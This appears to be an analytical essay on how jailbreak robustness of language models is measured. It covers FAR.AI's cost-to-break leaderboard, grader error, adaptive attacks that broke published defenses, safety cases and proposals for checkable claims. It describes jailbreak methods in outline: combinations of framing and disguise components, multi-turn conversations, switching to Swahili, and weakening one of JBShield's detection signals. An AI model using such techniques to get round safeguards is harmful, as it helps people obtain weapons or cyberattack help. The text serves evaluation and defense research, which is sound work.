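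Tests of GPT-5.5 also disagreed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. Either FAR.AI's toolkit couldn't produce anything like the institute's jailbreak, or OpenAI had blocked that technique by then. OpenAI had updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

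Neither team measured how long a skilled outsider without inside information would need to break GPT-5.6 Sol. It would probably take more than a few hours, but $14,000 worth of random attempts isn't a good estimate of the time needed either.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues took ideas from research papers, code repositories and online forums and rewrote them, because companies tend to block widely shared prompts. Of the 67 components in their toolkit, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 change the framing, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The components allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 selected at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

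The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general questions with an obviously harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first screened out attacks that didn't work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 54 counted as universal in that domain. With a perfect grader, an attack that works three quarters of the time would pass the first screen about 97 percent of the time, so the screening itself shouldn't have discarded many good attacks.

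| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expert guidance made attacks far more successful against the two weaker models. About 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 percent. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did might have found even more.

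The expert mostly succeeded where the random search did. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. The expert seems to have exploited known weak points much more efficiently without uncovering new kinds of weakness. The expert also found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the gap between the models more convincing, though the 500 attacks reflect one person's judgment.

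The exact prices are much less reliable than the ranking. The simplest method divides the money FAR.AI spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A more careful method estimates what an attacker would spend before finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per technique × techniques tried.

It assumes the attacker tries each technique on a few requests before running a full test. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

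*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, apparently from the simple method. The more careful method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screening, so costs for the same model and domain vary 40-fold within one test. The order of the domains also depends on the method. FAR.AI's announcement treats cyber as Grok's weakest domain, but by the careful method it was the most expensive of the four in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. Grok is still cheaper to break than Gemini by every method, and both are far cheaper than the other two models.

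The $14,000 figure is a statistical floor. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be

(1 − p)^1000,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. FAR.AI can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 combinations work. But 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000, so FAR.AI's own toolkit could still contain a great many universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. The floor is the same for Fable 5, so it can't show which of the two is harder to break.

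FAR.AI acknowledges that it didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible, leaving out the adaptive attacks that the UK institute is good at.

### Chance and grading

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an attack that passes a test once can fail when the test is repeated. An attack with a 70 percent chance of working on each of FAR.AI's 72 requests would reach the required 54 successes about one time in five, and an attack with an 80 percent chance would fall short about one time in nine. Two teams running identical attacks could therefore count different numbers of universal jailbreaks. Chance matters little for Grok 4.5, which had hundreds of jailbreaks, and it's unlikely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had none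 unless many attacks came close to 54 successes.

Tests of the same model can also disagree because of grading errors. In the 2025 joint evaluation, OpenAI's staff blamed the automated grader for most of the gap between its reasoning models and Anthropic's. FAR.AI checked its grader by having red-teamers read 600 answers. The grader counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

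That is a serious problem for a test with a 75 percent bar. At these error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of the requests for the grader to count 75 percent of them as successes. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real successes, so an attack that worked on every request would score only 67 percent on average and would usually fall short of the bar.

This weakens one of FAR.AI's most interesting findings, that none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. Still, the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so it was possible to meet the standard, and the finding isn't just an artifact. The estimate of missed successes comes from only 60 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 23 to 46 percent. The grader may also be more accurate on very clear, detailed answers, which the best attacks would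 tend to produce.

Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's errors don't affect the comparison between models, because it missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. They couldn't calculate a share for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, because the red-teamers found no successful jailbreaks in 100 randomly chosen answers from each. That is fairly good evidence that the grader didn't miss a large number of successes on those models, and it probably didn't on their successors either.

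Other tests are more sensitive to the opposite error, in which the grader flags a harmless answer as harmful. In OpenAI's adaptive tests, one harmful answer in any of the allowed attempts counts as a failure. If the grader wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless answers, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would pass a 100-attempt test only about 10 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that its scores vary more when more attempts are allowed, because both the model and the grader have to get every attempt right.

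### Domain and language

Davies's team took five hours to break the same model on biology requests and ten minutes on other requests, so two testers who tried different subjects could disagree completely about it without either making a mistake. Testers can also disagree about whether an update fixed a model's safeguards. Expert attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other domain they produced at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. A biologist testing both versions might report that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had fixed its safeguards, while a chemist would have found universal jailbreaks for an estimated $102 each.

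GPT-5.6's safeguards also seem weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8 percent of the risky biology content and 80.6 percent of the risky cyber content, so it missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber content. The two sets of examples may not be equally difficult, but the result is consistent with the institute's success in finding cyber jailbreaks.

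The language of a request can matter just as much. The GPT-4o prompt that Atil and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 never worked in English but worked on 47.5 percent of the requests in Swahili. A benchmark with equal numbers of English and Swahili requests would give a success rate of about 24 percent, which is much too high for English and much too low for Swahili.

### Which GPT-5.6 Sol?

Testing a model without its production safeguards can give a different result from testing the product. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted OpenAI's jailbreak tests about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Its responses to severe biology requests were slightly less safe, at 94.3 percent acceptable compared with 95.8 percent. OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, though some of that activity is presumably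 harmless. Someone who tested only the model without safeguards would miss this change and could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had made no progress.

OpenAI put much of its effort for GPT-5.6 into the systems around the model, then did more work on the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra. Tests of the models without those systems would therefore miss much of the improvement in GPT-5.6 and probably make Astra's improvement look more sudden than it was.

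Tests of a model with the same name may also cover different versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Someone who reported a jailbreak of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could have tested either version. FAR.AI's result applies to the July version and may not hold for the August one.

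A model's settings also affect the results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco reports that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points. An ordinary user of a product built on that model can't tell which setting the company chose. FAR.AI mostly used high reasoning settings, which it considers harder to jailbreak, but ran the first screen of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. That should have made those two models slightly easier to break, so the settings don't explain why they did better than Grok and Gemini.

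Some models also respond differently to different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester whose account hasn't been flagged might therefore find the model more permissive than a known attacker would. If the tester's attacks led OpenAI to flag the account, the model could become stricter partway through the test.

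### One message or a conversation

Cisco attacked 15 models, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could build on earlier answers. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded about 2 to 65 percent of the time with single messages and 8 to 88 percent of the time with conversations. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

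Compared with single messages, conversations raised the success rate by more than 54 points on Gemini 3 Pro and on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but lowered it on all three of Amazon's Nova models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate for single messages, at 2.2 percent, but its rate rose to 11.2 percent in conversations, where another model did better. A company choosing a chatbot for long customer conversations could easily pick the wrong one if it looked only at results for single messages.

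Cisco and F5 both publish robustness scores, and both sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry that models are unsafe without extra protection. This is a reason to be cautious about their more alarming conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt their rankings, since neither company obviously gains from making Claude look better than Grok.

### Good on one leaderboard, bad on another

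GPT-5.4's ranking varies widely between leaderboards. In late November 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked it fourth, with a score of 93.2 on an index where higher is safer. Cisco's attacks worked on it 2.7 percent of the time as single messages and 24.7 percent of the time in conversations. But 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* listed it as the riskiest of 26 models, because 492 of 1,385 attacks (36 percent) worked on it.

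The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. F5 Labs tests how easily common jailbreaks and prompt injections manipulate a model. 0DIN uses attacks that researchers have already confirmed on at least one model. If the people who submit them mostly attack OpenAI's models, the collection will contain more attacks that suit those models. 0DIN also tries more attacks on some models than others. It tried 1,683 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 300 more than on GPT-5.4, so even its own percentages aren't fully comparable across models.

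Scores on one leaderboard can also change when the model doesn't. An earlier edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) reports that three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had lost between 11 and 18 points since the previous edition. The largest of the three fell from 92.4 to 77.6. It's an open-weight model, and nobody can change the copies already downloaded. The most likely explanation is that F5 Labs changed its attacks. A company that compared one model's score from May with another's from June could have concluded that the second model was weaker when in fact the test had become harder.

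The leaderboards agree much better about the extremes. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.1 and Grok 4.3 at 16.3. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that a month later, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI had just ranked the same two models at or near opposite ends of its own leaderboard. Both organizations relied heavily on familiar kinds of attack, so their results aren't completely independent. But grading errors or an unlucky choice of requests are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

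FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the model entered F5's index at 65.4, well below GPT-5.4. The results may differ because F5 lowers a model's score for every attack that works, while FAR.AI's headline count excludes attacks that work on only half the requests in a domain.

### The newest models

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence for its newest generation of models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the company's own tests and attacks by outsiders. OpenAI also retested Astra with jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods.

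The results from fixed prompts exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had automated attackers write those prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. The adaptive tests are more persuasive because Astra still did better than its predecessors against attackers that could respond to its answers and were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. Both kinds of test left out the production safeguards. The results don't necessarily carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model.

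The evidence for Claude Fable 5.2 also comes mostly from its predecessors. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Fable 5 debuted at the top of F5's index, and Fable 5.1 was seventh in late November. This is weak evidence of a decline because Fable 5.1 was effectively tied with the models just above and below it. The models in third to ninth place were within about 1.5 points of each other, and the Qwen models had lost at least seven times that much between two editions.

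Grok has changed the most. Grok 4.5 was at the bottom of F5's index in August, and by late November Grok 4.7 was third, with a score of 93.3. F5 tested Grok 4.7 at a high setting, which might have raised its score, but FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 even at high reasoning. SpaceXAI therefore probably improved the safeguards, at least against common attacks. A developer can get a high score by training a model on attacks like the ones in the index, so it would take adaptive attacks to show how well the safeguards work against other attacks.

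F5's top ten at that time didn't include Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini model. They may have scored too low, or F5 may not have tested them yet. The results for older models aren't encouraging for Gemini 4, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an estimated $278 to break and Gemini 3 Pro did badly in long conversations. But Grok 4.5's results would have misled anyone trying to predict how Grok 4.7 would do against F5's attacks, and Google has had about as much time as xAI had to improve its safeguards.

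## What evidence should support a claim of robustness?

The best evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak is that skilled people who knew how its safeguards worked tried hard to get past them and failed. Developers and researchers more often report static tests, which use a fixed list of known attacks. Static tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but defenses that pass them have often failed soon afterwards.

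Researchers first saw this pattern with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, and researchers have proposed many defenses against this. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues were still breaking published defenses. Variants of simple, known attacks were usually enough once someone had adjusted them to the defense.

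In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models is repeating the mistake. Papers on new defenses tend to reuse old attack prompts or run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers were doing ten years earlier.

Language models are harder to test well than image models. Attack programs that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than people do. The equivalent programs for language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and experts routinely beat them, so a defender can't just run a standard program and report the result.

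### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. They used the same kind of test as each defense's inventors, but with a stronger attacker.

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack, which all repeat the same cycle. The program proposes some attacks, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best, and uses the scores to propose better ones. For each defense, the researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand. The researchers themselves checked the successful attacks, in case an attack had fooled the grader instead of the model.

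The table shows some of the results for the automated attacks.

| Defense | How it works | What it is meant to stop | Adaptive attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a specially optimized instruction | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the user's real task | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
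| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden task | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On static tests, attacks had worked as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, but the human attackers broke every defense they tried.

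These results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a static test is very weak evidence of robustness, but not that every safeguard is equally weak. Only two of the defenses tested, RPO and circuit breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. Those attacking the separate detectors could also see how confident each detector was, which probably helped a lot, and a company can hide this information from its users. The researchers also deliberately ignored the resources each attack required, because they wanted to know whether the defenses could fail at all. The study therefore doesn't refute a developer's claim that attackers need many hours of skilled work to succeed.

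Nasr and colleagues advise the inventors of a defense to spend time trying to break it by hand, since they probably know its weak points best. They also want inventors to publish their code and make it easy for outsiders to try to break the defense, and they want companies to tell human testers how their safeguards work. They warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target. They think an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

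The 2026 retest of JBShield exposed a weakness that old attacks didn't exploit. JBShield flags a prompt only if the internal signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking are both strong, so an attacker can get through by weakening one of them. Derya and Sunar's attack, which did this, succeeded up to 53.4 percent of the time against the detector and up to 30.7 percent against the full defense, which also tries to correct the model's behavior. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples didn't stop the attack, so the problem was the design rather than the tuning.

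### Attacks written by AI

Two of the three automated methods in Nasr and colleagues' study used a language model to write the attacks. In one, the researchers trained the model on the scores its attacks received, so that it learned to write better ones. In the other, the model rewrote the most promising attacks over many rounds.

On a selected set of tests, the rewriting method succeeded 69 percent of the time and people 100 percent. But the human figure counts a test as broken if any participant broke it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the rewriting method.

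Any lead humans had over automated attacks has probably shrunk since October 2025. Zhu and colleagues got 135 versions of the UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 automated attack from a single run. People designed the search in all these cases, but an AI agent that can do machine learning research can presumably improve the search too. If so, a test that used last year's automated attacks may be a poor guide to how well a model resists this year's attackers, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

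Testers also use AI to build the tests. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek model write harmful requests for FAR.AI's leaderboard and used open-weight models to rate many of them because closed models often refused. Defenders can use the same automation to generate attacks in bulk and train their safeguards on them.

### What does it mean if no attack succeeds?

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate per attempt is below about 1 percent. When all n attempts fail, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. FAR.AI's $14,000 floor comes from the same reasoning.

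Even at a 1 percent success rate per try, an attacker has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance in 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with 200 tries has at most a 5 percent chance of success, the tester would need about 11,700 failed attempts, or about 58 for each of the attacker's tries.

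A developer can also limit how many attempts the attacker gets. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, the 87 percent chance falls to 18 percent per account. Making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed would have the same effect. The attacker would need ten accounts to get back to 87 percent, so the value of the ban depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. The 300 attempts might consist of 30 techniques, each tried on ten requests. If each technique tends to work on nearly every request or on none, the test is closer to 30 independent attempts than 300. The limit is then about 10 percent of techniques, and an attacker needs only one that works.

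A larger sample also can't extend the result to other kinds of attack, because the rate p is an average over the kinds the tester sampled. With 300,000 failed attempts from an old collection of jailbreaks, the limit would be 0.001 percent, but it would apply only to jailbreaks like those in the collection, not to new techniques or old ones adjusted to the defense. A larger static test of MetaSecAlign could have measured the 2 percent rate more precisely, and the adaptive attack would still have worked 96 percent of the time.

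The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ in an estimated 1,736 hours. If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the result is compatible with as many as one every 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. The constant rate is a generous assumption, because one expert may find in a day what a hundred amateurs would never find. A total that combines their hours is therefore hard to interpret.

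### Was it really a success?

All of these figures depend on correctly judging which attacks worked. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6 percent of real successes. If a tester used a grader with that miss rate and it found no successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

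The opposite mistake, counting failed attacks as successes, matters most when success rates are low. If a grader makes this mistake on 2.3 percent of failed attacks, as FAR.AI's did, and a developer reports that the success rate fell from 4 to 3 percent, most of the successes in both figures may be grading errors.

Human readers are more reliable, but they make mistakes too. FAR.AI's grader and its human readers disagreed about 84 answers. Reviewers then reread those answers without knowing either decision and overturned the human label in 18 cases, about one in five.

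An answer can also break the rules without helping an attacker. In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a test that scores how useful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. They found that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or poor answers.

FAR.AI uses three scores to avoid counting such answers as successes. To count, an answer has to comply with the request, stay on the subject, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. A confident, detailed answer could still pass even if it were completely wrong.

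Graders should check whether a jailbroken model's answers are useful. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models keep more of their ability when jailbroken, so a test of last year's model is a poor guide to how useful the next model's answers will be.

Evaluators also need to check that the test requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models gave answers counted as harmful between 31 and 52 percent of the time without any jailbreak. One request was to explain how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering such requests doesn't make a model unsafe, so a test that counts those answers as failures rewards over-refusal.

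### When can two models' rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. They liken comparing rates that estimate different quantities to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. That would not be sound evidence for the new drug, but papers on jailbreaks make similar comparisons when they allow one attack more tries than another.

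A jailbreak's high success rate can come from repeated tries rather than from its technique. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model, unchanged, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary a lot. They got at least one supposedly harmful answer for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88 percent on that model with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders. Still, anyone who reports a success rate based on many tries should also report the rate for repeating the plain request that many times.

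The second condition can fail even when two models take exactly the same test, because a grader may misread one model's answers more often than the other's. If A is the measured success rate and α the true one, then on average

A = t · α + f · (1 − α),

where t is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the grader is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. For the first model, the grader counts 76 percent of successful attacks and 16 percent of failed attacks as successes, which gives a score of 46 percent. For the second, it counts 90 percent and 30 percent, which gives a score of 60 percent. A reader would conclude that the second model was much easier to jailbreak, although the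 scores differ only because of the grader's errors.

If testers have measured t and f for each model, they can correct the result with

α = (A − f) / (t − f),

which gives 50 percent for both. To do this they need people to label a sample of answers from every model, and papers rarely report that.

A difference in attack success rates can also be due to chance. Suppose attacks succeed on 5 of 100 requests for one model and 10 of 100 for another. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least that large would still appear more than one time in five.

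Even an accurate attack success rate is incomplete evidence of robustness. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks and five defenses on several measures, including whether an attack works again when repeated and whether it works on other models. Results across these measures often contradicted conclusions based on the success rate alone.

### What each kind of evidence supports

A developer can choose between several kinds of evidence, which support different claims:

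| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static test | The safeguards stop these known attacks | New attacks and adjusted old ones |
| Bounty | Many people failed to win this prize | Whether the best attackers took part |
| Expert hours | These people, with this access, needed at least this long | How long a better team would need |
| Cost to break | One model is harder than another for the same attacker | What an attacker with different tools would pay |
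| Monitoring in use | The developer catches some attacks on the real product | How many attacks it misses |
| Safety case | The remaining risk is below a stated limit | Whether the assumptions are true |

Static tests are most useful when a model fails them, because failing against attacks anyone can find online is a serious problem that doesn't take an expert to confirm. They are also a good way to check that an update hasn't broken a safeguard that used to work.

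The time experts need to jailbreak a model is probably the best single measure of robustness for the strongest models, because experts can respond to a defense as a serious attacker would. Davies reported a change from ten minutes to seven hours, which people can understand without knowing statistics. But times for two models are hard to compare unless the same team, or one of similar skill, attacks both with the same access.

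Monitoring is the only evidence in the table that comes from real attackers, but a fall in detected jailbreaks could mean either that fewer people are succeeding or that they have become better at hiding. To find out which, a developer could have its own red team attack the live product without warning the monitoring team. If the monitoring team catches 90 of 100 planted attacks, the developer has much more reason to trust the count of detected jailbreaks, at least for attacks like the planted ones.

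### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this assistant doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale attack above a certain level", and breaks it into smaller, testable claims.

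Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could gather such evidence for a hypothetical assistant. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work. When the system would have banned a red-teamer, it notifies them and adds a time penalty, but they keep their account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the bans, which determines the size of the penalty.

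The developer then estimates how many attackers would give up. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an attack takes 400 hours without AI, 200 hours with an unguarded assistant, and 350 hours with a guarded one, because the attacker spends 150 hours getting past the safeguards. Suppose that 10 people would be willing to spend 400 hours, 12 would spend 350, and 40 would spend 200. Releasing the unguarded assistant would add 30 potential attackers, while releasing the guarded one would add two. The developer compares the added risk with a limit it set beforehand.

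This shows whether the safeguards are good enough, which an attack success rate can't. It also shows that 150 hours of extra work could be plenty in one situation and useless in another, depending on how patient the attackers are.

The weakness is that nobody knows how patient attackers are, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate it. If the true figure for 350 hours were 25 people instead of 12, the number of added attackers would be 15 instead of two. The argument also holds only if the red-teamers are better than the attackers they stand in for and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A safety case at least puts these assumptions in writing, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

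Clymer and colleagues also account for safeguards getting weaker as attackers learn. In their example, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer pays for reported jailbreaks and watches for new ones on social media and black markets. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, assuming it needs up to a month to fix a problem. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk gets that high. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but a real developer would need to choose a period and show that it can act within it.

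According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to explore documentation modeled on safety cases.

### A minimum standard and a fuller process

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a much lower bar. A model meets Version 1.0 if nobody can easily find a combination of the listed techniques that reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues chose this bar because several companies already use publicly described defenses that can meet it.

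Failing the standard is therefore strong evidence that a model is weak. An attacker can break the model with familiar techniques, and the developer could have prevented this by copying its competitors' defenses. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because Version 1.0 covers only static attacks. FAR.AI says a pass doesn't certify a model as secure, and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defenses change.

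FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This seems sensible as long as buyers use the standard only to rule models out, because a pass isn't enough evidence to buy a model without further testing.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a process instead of a pass mark. It recommends that a developer:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind;
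2. list the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time;
3. collect evidence that they work, and have third parties gather or assess some of it;
4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

The first step matters because a developer who has written down the requirement before testing can't easily redefine a jailbreak after someone finds one. The last step is the weakest because the developer still decides whether its own evidence is sufficient. The institute recommends showing the reasoning to outsiders for criticism, but it doesn't say how many hours or attempts would be enough.

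*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends further details that would make claims easier to compare. Developers would report results for each major way they offer a model, not just once per model. They would also report how often the safeguards flag harmless requests, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs after a bypass.

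### Does publishing the evidence help attackers?

To judge a claim of robustness, a reader mostly needs to know who the testers were, which version of the model they attacked, how long they spent and how they judged success. Developers can publish all of this without showing an attacker what to type. They can reasonably object that more detailed evidence would help attackers, since a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish when others can reuse it.

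FAR.AI handled the problem by publishing its results without details of the successful jailbreaks. It gave the companies a full version before publication, and governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request it. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests that developers publish a redacted version of their reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with secure access to companies' private information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework." Auditors with the full records could also recompute a success rate using a different grader or number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is often impossible from published results.

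Secrecy about how a defense works offers some protection. The automated attack on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95 percent with it. But a defense that fails three times out of four against an attacker who doesn't know it exists is weak, and secrecy may keep its users from finding out. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that withholding their attack methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because companies would go on using defenses that only look robust. As researchers they benefit from publishing, but their results support the argument.

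A harder objection is that a ranking tells attackers which model to choose. FAR.AI itself expects attackers to try other models when one refuses. Still, it estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58, so an attacker could have discovered the weakness cheaply without the leaderboard. Customers and regulators probably wouldn't have run that test. The objection is stronger for a well-defended model, where knowing which layer of defense is weakest could save an attacker weeks. In that case, the developer can publish the result for the whole system and give the results for each layer only to auditors.

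### A claim that others can check

A typical vague claim would be "Model X is our safest model yet and is highly resistant to jailbreaks." It is hard to imagine a test result that would prove this false. A better claim about the same invented model might read:

> Between October 5 and October 30, 2026, ten paid experts spent 600 hours trying to jailbreak version 4.1 of Model X to get help with biological weapons. They used the public programming interface with all safeguards on. Each had already jailbroken another leading model. The company told them how the safeguards worked, let them use automated attacks and didn't ban their accounts. A technique counted as universal if it got usable answers to at least 75 of 100 requests. The best technique got 31. The result is compatible with experts like these finding a universal jailbreak every 200 hours on average. Two biologists checked every answer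 that the automated grader counted as a success and 500 that it counted as failures. They found four successes the grader had missed. During the same month, the safeguards blocked about one in 2,000 harmless requests from ordinary users and one in 30 from working biologists. This claim doesn't cover other kinds of harm, other versions, or copies of the model without these safeguards. It expires on January 31, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or its safeguards, or if anyone finds a technique that works on more than 50 of the requests.

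The company gives the best partial result because a technique that works on 31 requests might reach 75 with only some improvement. It lists biologists separately because an average over all users would hide how often the safeguards interrupt their work. The claim covers how hard the model is to break, not how much damage a successful attacker could do, which is closer to what Anthropic's severity scale is meant to measure.

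Another team could challenge this claim by finding a universal jailbreak within 20 hours with the same access, or by showing that many of the 100 requests were harmless. The expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, but it means the company has to test the model again or stop making the claim.
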